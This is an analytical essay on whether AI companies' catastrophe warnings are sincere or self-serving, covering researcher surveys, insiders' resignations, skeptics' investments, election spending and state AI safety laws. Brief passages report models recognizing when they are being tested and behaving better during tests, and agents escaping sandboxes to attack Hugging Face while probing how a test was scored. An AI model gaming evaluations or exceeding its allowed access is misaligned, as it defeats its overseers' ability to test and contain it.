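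Other differences in who answered seem to have mattered little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Women were one exception, responding at about two thirds of the base rate. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often. They were more worried than average, so their lower response rate would have slightly reduced the level of concern the survey measured.

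Surveys of AI researchers cannot correct for who chooses to become one. People who expect little from the technology are unlikely to spend a career on it, and people who find it monstrous may stay away too. With that reservation, a median estimate of 5% to 10% among ordinary researchers looks fairly solid. Self-selection is a much bigger problem for higher estimates such as Christiano's, because they come mostly from people who were already worried when they started the work.

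### What Amodei said before Anthropic

According to Alexander, the heads of the AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and Amodei is his main example. On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser (MIRI's director), Jacob Steinhardt (a Stanford graduate student), and Holden Karnofsky (who then helped lead the charity evaluator GiveWell). In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei mostly argues the skeptical side.

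Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. When it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. Amodei thought this would be a strange machine, because an AI that understood people well enough to please them would be unlikely to pursue such a crude goal. He suggested that a large fraction of the AIs that could otherwise end the world might misunderstand it so badly that they would never become a threat. He accepted that, mathematically, most possible AIs would pursue some worthless goal such as making paperclips.

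MIRI (2014) summarized the disagreements. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to inspect the internal state of an AI that only answered questions, while Yudkowsky expected the insides of such programs to be opaque at first. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, to which Yudkowsky replied, "No, it is hard."

In July 2017 Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI could not destroy humanity if its makers handled safety badly enough. But he disagreed with people at places like MIRI who thought this likely. He wanted to take it seriously "at the very least as a tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for, and thought the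 most probable outcome might be that things turned out fine. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He added that he was not trying to slow AI progress, though in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow it.

So Amodei's warnings in 2013, 2017 and 2026 differed. He took the subject seriously from the start and became more alarmed later. The remedy he proposes has changed less. Alexander notes that in the 2017 interview, Amodei hoped AI organizations could be brought to cooperate on safety as their number grew. Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired that year to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the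 company would raise more money and win.

These records are hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei made up the danger to sell shares in Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. They don't show that his interest in the company had no influence on his later statements. A doctor who recommended a drug for years before buying shares in its maker did not form that opinion because of the shares, but owning them could still make the doctor slow to notice new evidence against the drug or inclined to overstate evidence in its favor.

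Improvements in the models are a likelier explanation for Amodei's growing alarm than his financial stake. The models improved enormously over those years, and Hinton and Bengio, who don't run AI companies, also became much more worried. But Amodei's stake grew over the same period, so a critic can still blame it, and nobody can separate the two causes in one man's case.

Sam Altman's record fits Alexander's claim less well. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI announced its founding that December, so he was not a distant observer. Safety was also a large part of OpenAI's pitch to its first donors and recruits. When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, Yudkowsky and Soares say, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic impacts but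 did not mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

An executive trying to scare lawmakers into passing favorable rules would presumably have mentioned extinction to them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no wish to defend Altman, conclude that AI executives say different things to different audiences and that the companies routinely play down the danger.

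### What it cost to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Alexander writes that this "could have" cost him $2 million in shares, and Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that the shares probably made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May, after Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' earned shares, so Kokotajlo apparently did not lose his. But he had no assurance of this when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere.

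Kokotajlo also knew he was giving up a well-paid career, and he went on to start a nonprofit that warns about AI. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. The nonprofit gives him a different kind of interest, since his standing now depends on people taking the danger seriously, but very few people would risk most of their savings to get a reputation.

Jacob Coxon's case is more recent and a little less dramatic than it first sounded. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The headline on Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) says he spent three years there, but the Associated Press article below it says he divided those years between Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees must stay six months before they own any shares, so he left two months too early. Mills gives no value for the shares, so Alexander's "millions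 of dollars", which he qualifies with "likely", is a guess.

Those two months are still good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. Somebody who only wanted attention could have waited until November, collected the first shares, and then resigned and told the same story. Coxon also concluded that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but Mills reports that Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. If talk of catastrophe raises the value of AI companies, as the sales argument holds, he still stands to gain. If it frightens investors instead, his warnings hurt his own savings.

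In either case, his resignation is better evidence of his state of mind than of Anthropic's conduct. Coxon said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that competitive pressure would force it to. His most concrete observation was that models now know when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This insider's report has some value because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than outside it. The rest of his argument was a forecast that people outside the company could also make.

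Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Senior employees rarely say such things about an employer that is preparing to sell shares. But Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so he is one of the people who chose this work because they were worried.

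Resignations are also hard to count fairly. Alexander says dozens of people have left AI companies and then raised the alarm. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but researchers who leave because the work is dull or because they decide the danger is overblown rarely announce it. Without knowing how many left for such reasons, nobody can tell whether dozens is a large share of departures.

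Giving up money also cannot show that a belief is accurate. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would fall on May 21. He was plainly sincere. Kokotajlo and Coxon had better evidence than Fitzpatrick, because they had worked with the most advanced models. An insider's willingness to give up money for a belief is some evidence about what insiders see. How much weight a listener should give it depends partly on how often people make such sacrifices for beliefs that turn out false.

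### When a sincere warning is also an advertisement

In his resignation post, Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that fear and marketing "are not mutually exclusive". A warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, just as a customer's honest complaint that a chili sauce is unbearably hot may help sell it. Serazio also points out that researchers and executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. The warnings did not scare investors off, though Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings attracted them either.

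If Serazio is right, critics have to stop accusing people like Kokotajlo and Coxon of lying. They can still argue that the companies gain from the warnings, and that this affects which warnings the public hears. Nothing Kokotajlo or Coxon gave up answers that argument, because it does not depend on what they believe. A company has little reason to correct an honest employee whose exaggerated fears benefit it, but strong reason to correct one who exaggerates a defect in its product. Over time, the warnings the public hears may be sincere but more frightening, on average, than what employees as a whole believe.

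Under Serazio's argument, Coxon's resignation is part of the sales pitch, just as a speech by Amodei is. A warning from a retired professor with no shares would be too, because any statement that AI is dangerously powerful implies that AI is powerful. The argument applies equally to every warning, so it doesn't help distinguish exaggerated warnings from accurate ones and is a poor reason to discount any particular witness.

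A company's interest is easier to see in what it adds to the warning than in the warning itself. Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI is extremely dangerous and want the race to stop. They say they told Altman and Musk that the idea of OpenAI seemed foolish before the two founded it, and that they advised Amodei against building ever larger models. Amodei also believes AI is dangerous but thinks careful companies should keep building it. Anthropic's existence depends on that second belief, and its founders would find it very hard to give up. Amodei held something like it in 2017, when he told Wiblin that disaster was not the default outcome, so the company did not create the belief. But a legislator who accepts Serazio's argument should be more wary of what the companies say about managing the danger than of what they say about the danger itself.

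Listeners can also accept the warning without accepting the companies' remedy. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that even the people who build AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". He said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which is much more than Amodei asked for three days later.

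## The counter-charge that skeptics have interests too

A pause like the one Sanders proposed would cost chip makers and AI investors a lot of money, and several of the best-known skeptics belong to one group or the other. People who take the warnings seriously therefore respond that skeptics have interests too. Alexander, for example, points out that LeCun has his own AI company. If Amodei's shares in Anthropic are a reason to doubt his warnings, the reassurances of a rival who owns shares in another AI company are open to the same doubt. The counter-charge has the same limits as the hype charge, because a skeptic's financial interest shows neither that the skeptic is insincere nor that AI is dangerous.

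### What the leading skeptics own

LeCun headed AI research at Facebook, now Meta, for more than a decade and oversaw its Llama language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). Meta let almost anyone download Llama, so a law against releasing powerful models openly would have hurt its strategy. LeCun left in 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put AMI's value at $3.5 billion before the investment and listed Nvidia and Samsung among the investors.

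LeCun's company, AMI, is trying to build systems that understand the physical world, on the theory that chatbots will never reach human-level intelligence just by growing larger. Most forecasts of near-term catastrophe assume that something like today's systems will soon reach that level. If those forecasts are right, AMI has probably made a bad bet, so LeCun has a financial reason to think they are wrong. But he thought so before AMI existed. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" for *Scientific American*, and in 2023, while Meta was spending heavily on language models, he called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. His opinion led to the company, much as Amodei's led to Anthropic.

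LeCun usually discusses other people's motives rather than his own. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, and called Amodei "deluded". Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he advised the public not to listen to chief executives about mass job losses, because he said they had a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. The same advice could apply to LeCun, who sells a rival approach through AMI. However, he told Forlini that talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which puts him at odds with Serazio and the other critics who call it a sales pitch.

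Some of LeCun's claims can be checked without considering what he owns. He blames the July attack on Hugging Face on engineers who built "leaky" sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which companies test their models), and says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". METR found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. So the agents were pursuing their assignment, as LeCun says, but nobody had told them to break into another company to do it. LeCun's shares don't settle whether the attack is a problem of poorly built sandboxes or a reason to fear more capable agents.

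Jensen Huang has the most obvious interest. He runs Nvidia, the leading supplier of the chips that train frontier models, and a slowdown in training would cut its sales. In June 2025 he said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang also wanted government permission to sell advanced chips around the world, despite fears that they would strengthen China's military, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Analysts estimated that one deal, with the United Arab Emirates, could bring Nvidia up to $200 billion.

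Huang answers that export bans backfire because they push Chinese companies to develop more powerful chips of their own. That could be true no matter how much Nvidia earns. Amodei, who has long supported strict export controls, has an interest too, because controls that reduce Nvidia's sales also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, in Elon Musk's xAI and in the French company Mistral, which releases models openly. It has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded because he thought superhuman AI could be dangerous. Andreessen sits on the president's science and technology council with Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Daily Signal. He argues that varying state laws hurt small companies most, and wrote on X in November 2025 that "a 50-state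 patchwork is a startup killer". But Andreessen Horowitz makes its money by investing in startups, so protecting them also serves his own interest. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen counted people who earn a living by spreading panic about AI as probable bootleggers. By the same test, an investor who takes a share of the profits when AI companies grow would count too.

Andrew Ng's AI Fund starts and finances AI companies, and his DeepLearning.AI sells courses on using AI. In April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so not all of his interests align with his opinions. After Ng said in 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction, Hinton replied on X that his own departure from Google didn't fit that theory. Ng argues that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, because a model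 is like an electric motor, which somebody can put in a blender or a bomb. Such a rule would presumably benefit the startups that AI Fund backs, along with everybody else who builds on open models.

### The adviser with 449 stakes

David Sacks drew more scrutiny than the others because he made AI policy while he owned AI investments. A federal criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, but the government may waive the ban if the interest is "not so substantial" that it would affect the official's service. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025. Its lawyers wrote that he had started or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a conflict, including his stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI.

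The New York Times then counted the technology investments that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had kept, and found 708, of which 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The official filings listed 438 of those 449 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names.

Both figures could be accurate, because they probably measure different things. An investor who owned $99 million of Meta stock and $1 million of shares spread over 449 startups could sell the Meta stock, disposing of 99% of the money, and still own 449 stakes. Sacks's public filings give neither the value of his remaining stakes nor the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't tell how well this example fits him. Small stakes also matter more than their present price suggests, because venture capitalists buy them hoping that a few will become enormous.

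Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him "a lot of money". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His lawyer called the *Times* article a "hit piece", according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*.

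A second dispute concerned Sacks's status as a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers, who may keep outside jobs but serve no more than 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which eight members of Congress asked him to account for his days, since he was relying on looser ethics rules that Congress had written for short service. He left the post in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time, as Bose reported for Reuters. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures.

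Sacks's interest fits his policy closely. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that Sacks had helped shape, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. Startups like the ones Craft owns would save money if those laws were struck down. They would also suffer if Sacks is right that large developers use fear to keep startups out, or if Congress set up the regulator he derides as a "DMV for AI" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks would favor the same laws whether he was acting on his investments or his stated beliefs, so nobody can tell from his policy choices which one motivates him. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants to pause work on superintelligence, told NPR that he cared less about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgment.

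### Money in the 2026 elections

Both camps spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites the writer Molly White's finding that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future, the larger network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Brockman's donations make it hard to sort companies into those that warn of catastrophic risk and those that dismiss it, because Altman, who heads OpenAI, signed the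 2023 extinction statement.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was started months later to counter Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Even so, a group that can pay its researchers and lobbyists with a restricted gift has more of its other money free for campaigns.

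Meta ran a separate operation aimed at state races, which the count of House and Senate seats does not include. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the company planned to spend $65 million to help state politicians friendly to the AI industry.

The two networks fought hardest in June over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Assemblymember Alex Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on large frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to elect him. Sledge calculated from federal records that the networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In this race, the side that warns about AI outspent the side that wants light rules by almost two to one, which is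 hard to reconcile with the idea of underfunded scientists facing a rich industry.

Neither network got much for its money in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI systems that "maybe kill us all". So at least one campaign finance expert thought talk of catastrophe had hurt the industry at the polls.

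The donations are good evidence of which laws the donors want, but poor evidence of what they believe about catastrophe. A person can fear AI and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, or doubt the danger and want tighter rules for other reasons.

### Professors and the industry's money

Most academics own no part of a frontier developer, but many depend on the industry for research money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched public information about the computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the AI professors whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. The share across all the faculty may be quite different.

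Later work suggests that the dependence has grown. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. They also found that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, so a professor who wants to study such a model often needs a company's permission or computers. Also in 2023, Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues found that the share of language processing papers with industry authors grew 180% between 2017 and 2022.

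None of these researchers asked whether professors who take industry money worry less about catastrophe. Google and Microsoft fund universities, but senior people at both companies signed the extinction statement, so it isn't obvious which view would please these sponsors. Grace's survey found worry about extinction among both academic and industry researchers, which suggests that a company salary doesn't change researchers' views much. Industry money may affect what academics choose to study more than what they conclude. Safety donors have also funded professors. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose founder, Stuart Russell, has prominently warned of catastrophic risk.

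Some skeptics have no evident financial stake. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his former doctoral student, who earlier worked at Facebook, sell a book and write a popular newsletter, but would gain nothing obvious from weak regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, because laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but companies need years to turn a method into a product, and hospitals, banks and power plants need longer still to rebuild their work around it. In their view, people keep control during those years because they decide, step by step, what to hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies because this would concentrate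 power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

The July attack is a problem for part of this argument. Slow adoption protects a hospital from a bad AI system it hasn't bought, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the damage was small and that better security would have stopped it. That reply is close to LeCun's view of the episode, but they have no AI company to protect.

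In a 2024 essay, the two made an objection that matters more for lawmaking, arguing that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses have burned, but no class of past events resembles an AI takeover, and no tested theory predicts one. A lawyer attacking an AI safety law could use this argument without mentioning anyone's financial interests, and could cite Grace's description of her own survey's answers as rough estimates. The argument doesn't show that the risk is low, however, and a legislature without a reliable number must still decide whether to act.

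Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, also has no company to defend. She argued in *The New York Times* in 2019 that a machine brilliant at everything would have too much common sense to wreck the world carrying out a careless instruction. Amodei told Yudkowsky something similar in 2013. When people with opposite interests have at some point found the same argument persuasive, it deserves an answer on its merits.

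### Who resembles the tobacco industry?

In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a joint campaign. They financed research, promoted scientists who doubted the link, and told the public that the question was open. An executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, summed up the method in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found 39 that concluded it was harmless, 29 of them written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

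Oil companies did something similar with climate change. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty in the science.

People on several sides of the AI debate compare technology companies to the tobacco industry. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told *The Guardian* in 2024 that technology companies were delaying regulation by distracting the public from existential risk, as cigarette companies had distracted it from lung cancer. Gebru says nearly the reverse, that talk of extinction is the distraction. The Abdallas compare large technology companies to tobacco companies because both paid for academic research that improved their image and gave them influence over scientists. Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November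 2025 that AI companies had to talk about the dangers, or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies that knew of dangers and kept quiet.

Amodei's version of the tobacco comparison best matches what the cigarette companies did wrong, which was to hide what they knew. By that standard, a company that publishes alarming test results is unlike a tobacco company, and an investor who pays to defeat legislators who wrote safety laws looks somewhat more like one. But Leading the Future's donors are open about wanting light regulation, and LeCun and Andreessen appear to say in public what they think. The cigarette companies' campaign was a fraud because executives privately knew better, as their memos showed, and no comparable memo has surfaced from a leading AI skeptic.

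The evidence also differs. By the mid-1950s, scientists had compared the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers, so the industry had to pay people to dispute a harm that had already happened. AI catastrophe is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it without the industry's help. Cigarette makers also took the same public position for decades, while AI companies have disagreed, and even Brockman and Altman, who work at the same company, do not seem to agree.

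Tobacco companies eventually split too, in a way that suits the critics of Anthropic better than the 1950s do. In the 2000s Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, supported a bill to give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes. Its smaller competitors opposed the bill and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for other brands to catch up with the leader. Congress passed it in 2009. The competitors had good grounds to suspect Philip Morris's motives, but cigarettes were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

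## Whether the companies' conduct fits the charge

Philip Morris supported a law that would help it keep its lead over smaller brands. If the leading AI companies warn of catastrophe for a similar reason, their lobbying should show it. If the warnings are advertising, the evidence should be in when the companies issue them and in outside tests of the models.

### What the companies asked legislators for

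SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have cost the large developers more than any state law passed since. It would have required safety plans and audits, let the attorney general sue before anyone was hurt, and made clearer that a developer could share responsibility for a disaster its model helped to cause.

Most of the large developers fought the bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, partly because chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are a matter of national security, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to Local News Matters. The Markup (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters.

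This is a problem for the theory of regulatory capture. Opponents said the bill would cripple open-source AI. If they were right, Google and OpenAI stood to gain from it, because they keep their best models closed. Yet both companies opposed it, as did Meta, which gave its models away. If the opponents were wrong, the bill would not have protected the big companies from competition.

Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. After they adopted many of its changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had objected to a new state agency that would write detailed safety guidance and to penalties before any harm occurred. It still disliked the whistleblower protections, which it thought people could abuse, and the short deadlines for reporting incidents. All of these provisions would have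 burdened Anthropic, so most of its requests look like those of any company trying to reduce its obligations. But Anthropic also praised the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its safety plan, a link that a company worried only about its own costs would have opposed.

Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted that California should "probably pass" the bill. xAI was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, and Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggested that his motives might be mixed, since he had called for a pause in 2023 while continuing his own AI work. Employees of the leading companies also signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), though OpenAI opposed it. If the warnings were a coordinated campaign for favorable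 rules, the companies and their worried staff would presumably have lobbied on the same side.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept EU or federal commitments instead | No clear public position | Called it "a positive step" |
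| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the signed version | Supported the signed version | No clear public position | Belongs to a group that ran ads against it |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported | Supported | Partner of a trade group that opposed it | No clear public position |
| EU code of practice for AI models, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign |
| Federal preemption (overriding state AI laws) | Opposed without a federal standard to replace them | Prefers federal rules to state ones | Lobbied for a ten-year ban on state laws | Lobbied for a ten-year ban on state laws |

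The *Financial Times* reported the lobbying for the ten-year ban in June 2025, and Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times* that month. The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with Europe's AI Act, which binds the companies whether or not they sign.

The companies became more supportive of state laws as the laws became less demanding. SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, all to reduce opposition. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days after the date of the amended text, and wrote that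 it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Kahn reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, which is $1 million about every eight minutes. Because the fine is so small, Anthropic's support reveals little about its motives.

In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than Governor Kathy Hochul was willing to sign. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had crossed out the bill's text and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, had run advertisements against the original bill, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that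 OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law she signed.

Illinois then passed SB 315, which added the annual outside audits that California and New York had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups fought it. One of those groups, Chamber of Progress, has partners including Google, Apple and Amazon, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The trade association NetChoice (2026) testified that no certified auditors or recognized methods existed, yet companies would face penalties of up to $3 million. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replied that auditors would only check whether a company follows its own published plan, and that the duty starts in 2028. That answers NetChoice fairly well. But a company with a vague plan could pass easily, so OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting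 a weaker check than the word "audit" suggests.

A dispute over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, is more revealing because much more money was at stake. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability if its model helped kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, but Anthropic opposed it, and one of Anthropic's policy staff called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026).

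OpenAI plainly had its own interests in mind, but its conduct doesn't fit the hype charge. The shield would matter only after a mass-casualty event or an enormous loss, so a company that privately thought such disasters were fiction would have had little reason to spend effort on it, except perhaps to discourage weak lawsuits. Anthropic acted against its financial interest here, because a catastrophe caused by one of its own models could bankrupt it under ordinary liability law.

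### Which companies the state laws cover

The complaint that these laws crush startups depends on who has to obey them. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The main duties apply only to a developer of such a model that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting companies under the same ownership. Under SB 53, the duties work like this:

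| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained a frontier model and earns over $500 million a year | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish risk assessments with new models; report serious incidents; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Has trained a frontier model but earns $500 million or less | Publish a short description of each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses; report serious incidents |
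| Has not trained a frontier model | None |

The $20 million firm that a fixed cost of $5 million would ruin therefore pays nothing under these laws unless it has trained a frontier model. If Yann LeCun's company, AMI, spent the $1.03 billion it raised in March on a model above the threshold, it would only have to publish a short web page and report serious incidents to California. The full set of duties applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others of similar size, so a company that wanted to use SB 53 against its rivals could hurt only those best able to pay.

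Not all startups are reassured. In 2024, before the $500 million line existed, more than 130 founders and the startup investor Y Combinator signed a letter saying that SB 1047's "vague language" could "kill California tech", though the bill covered only very expensive models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups still dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them. He doesn't give their reasons. One may be that large customers could demand the same safety paperwork from every supplier. Another may be that a growing company takes on all the main duties when its revenue passes $500 million.

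More companies will also cross the threshold of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. The California committee cited projections that some models would use about 100 times as much computing power by 2026 as models did in 2023, and could use 10,000 times as much by 2030. The revenue test protects small companies from most of the consequences, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year. A law with a fixed computing threshold and no revenue test would gradually come to burden startups as the critics describe.

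### Amodei's answer

In August 2026, Amodei replied on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of wanting to concentrate AI in a few hands. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and said Anthropic had objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low. He also said Anthropic wanted the government to test the most advanced models more strictly than others, and to slow the best models while leaving alone the companies that were catching up. He argued that this would hurt the leading companies' business and help their challengers, including those with open models.

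The record mostly supports him. He is wrong that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below the revenue line, because those that have trained a frontier model must still produce the lighter report. His critics could also point out that Anthropic, in endorsing SB 53, called the computing threshold acceptable but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Lowering the threshold would bring more companies under the law. Anthropic may have been worried only about dangerous models from small developers, but the change would help a large company either way.

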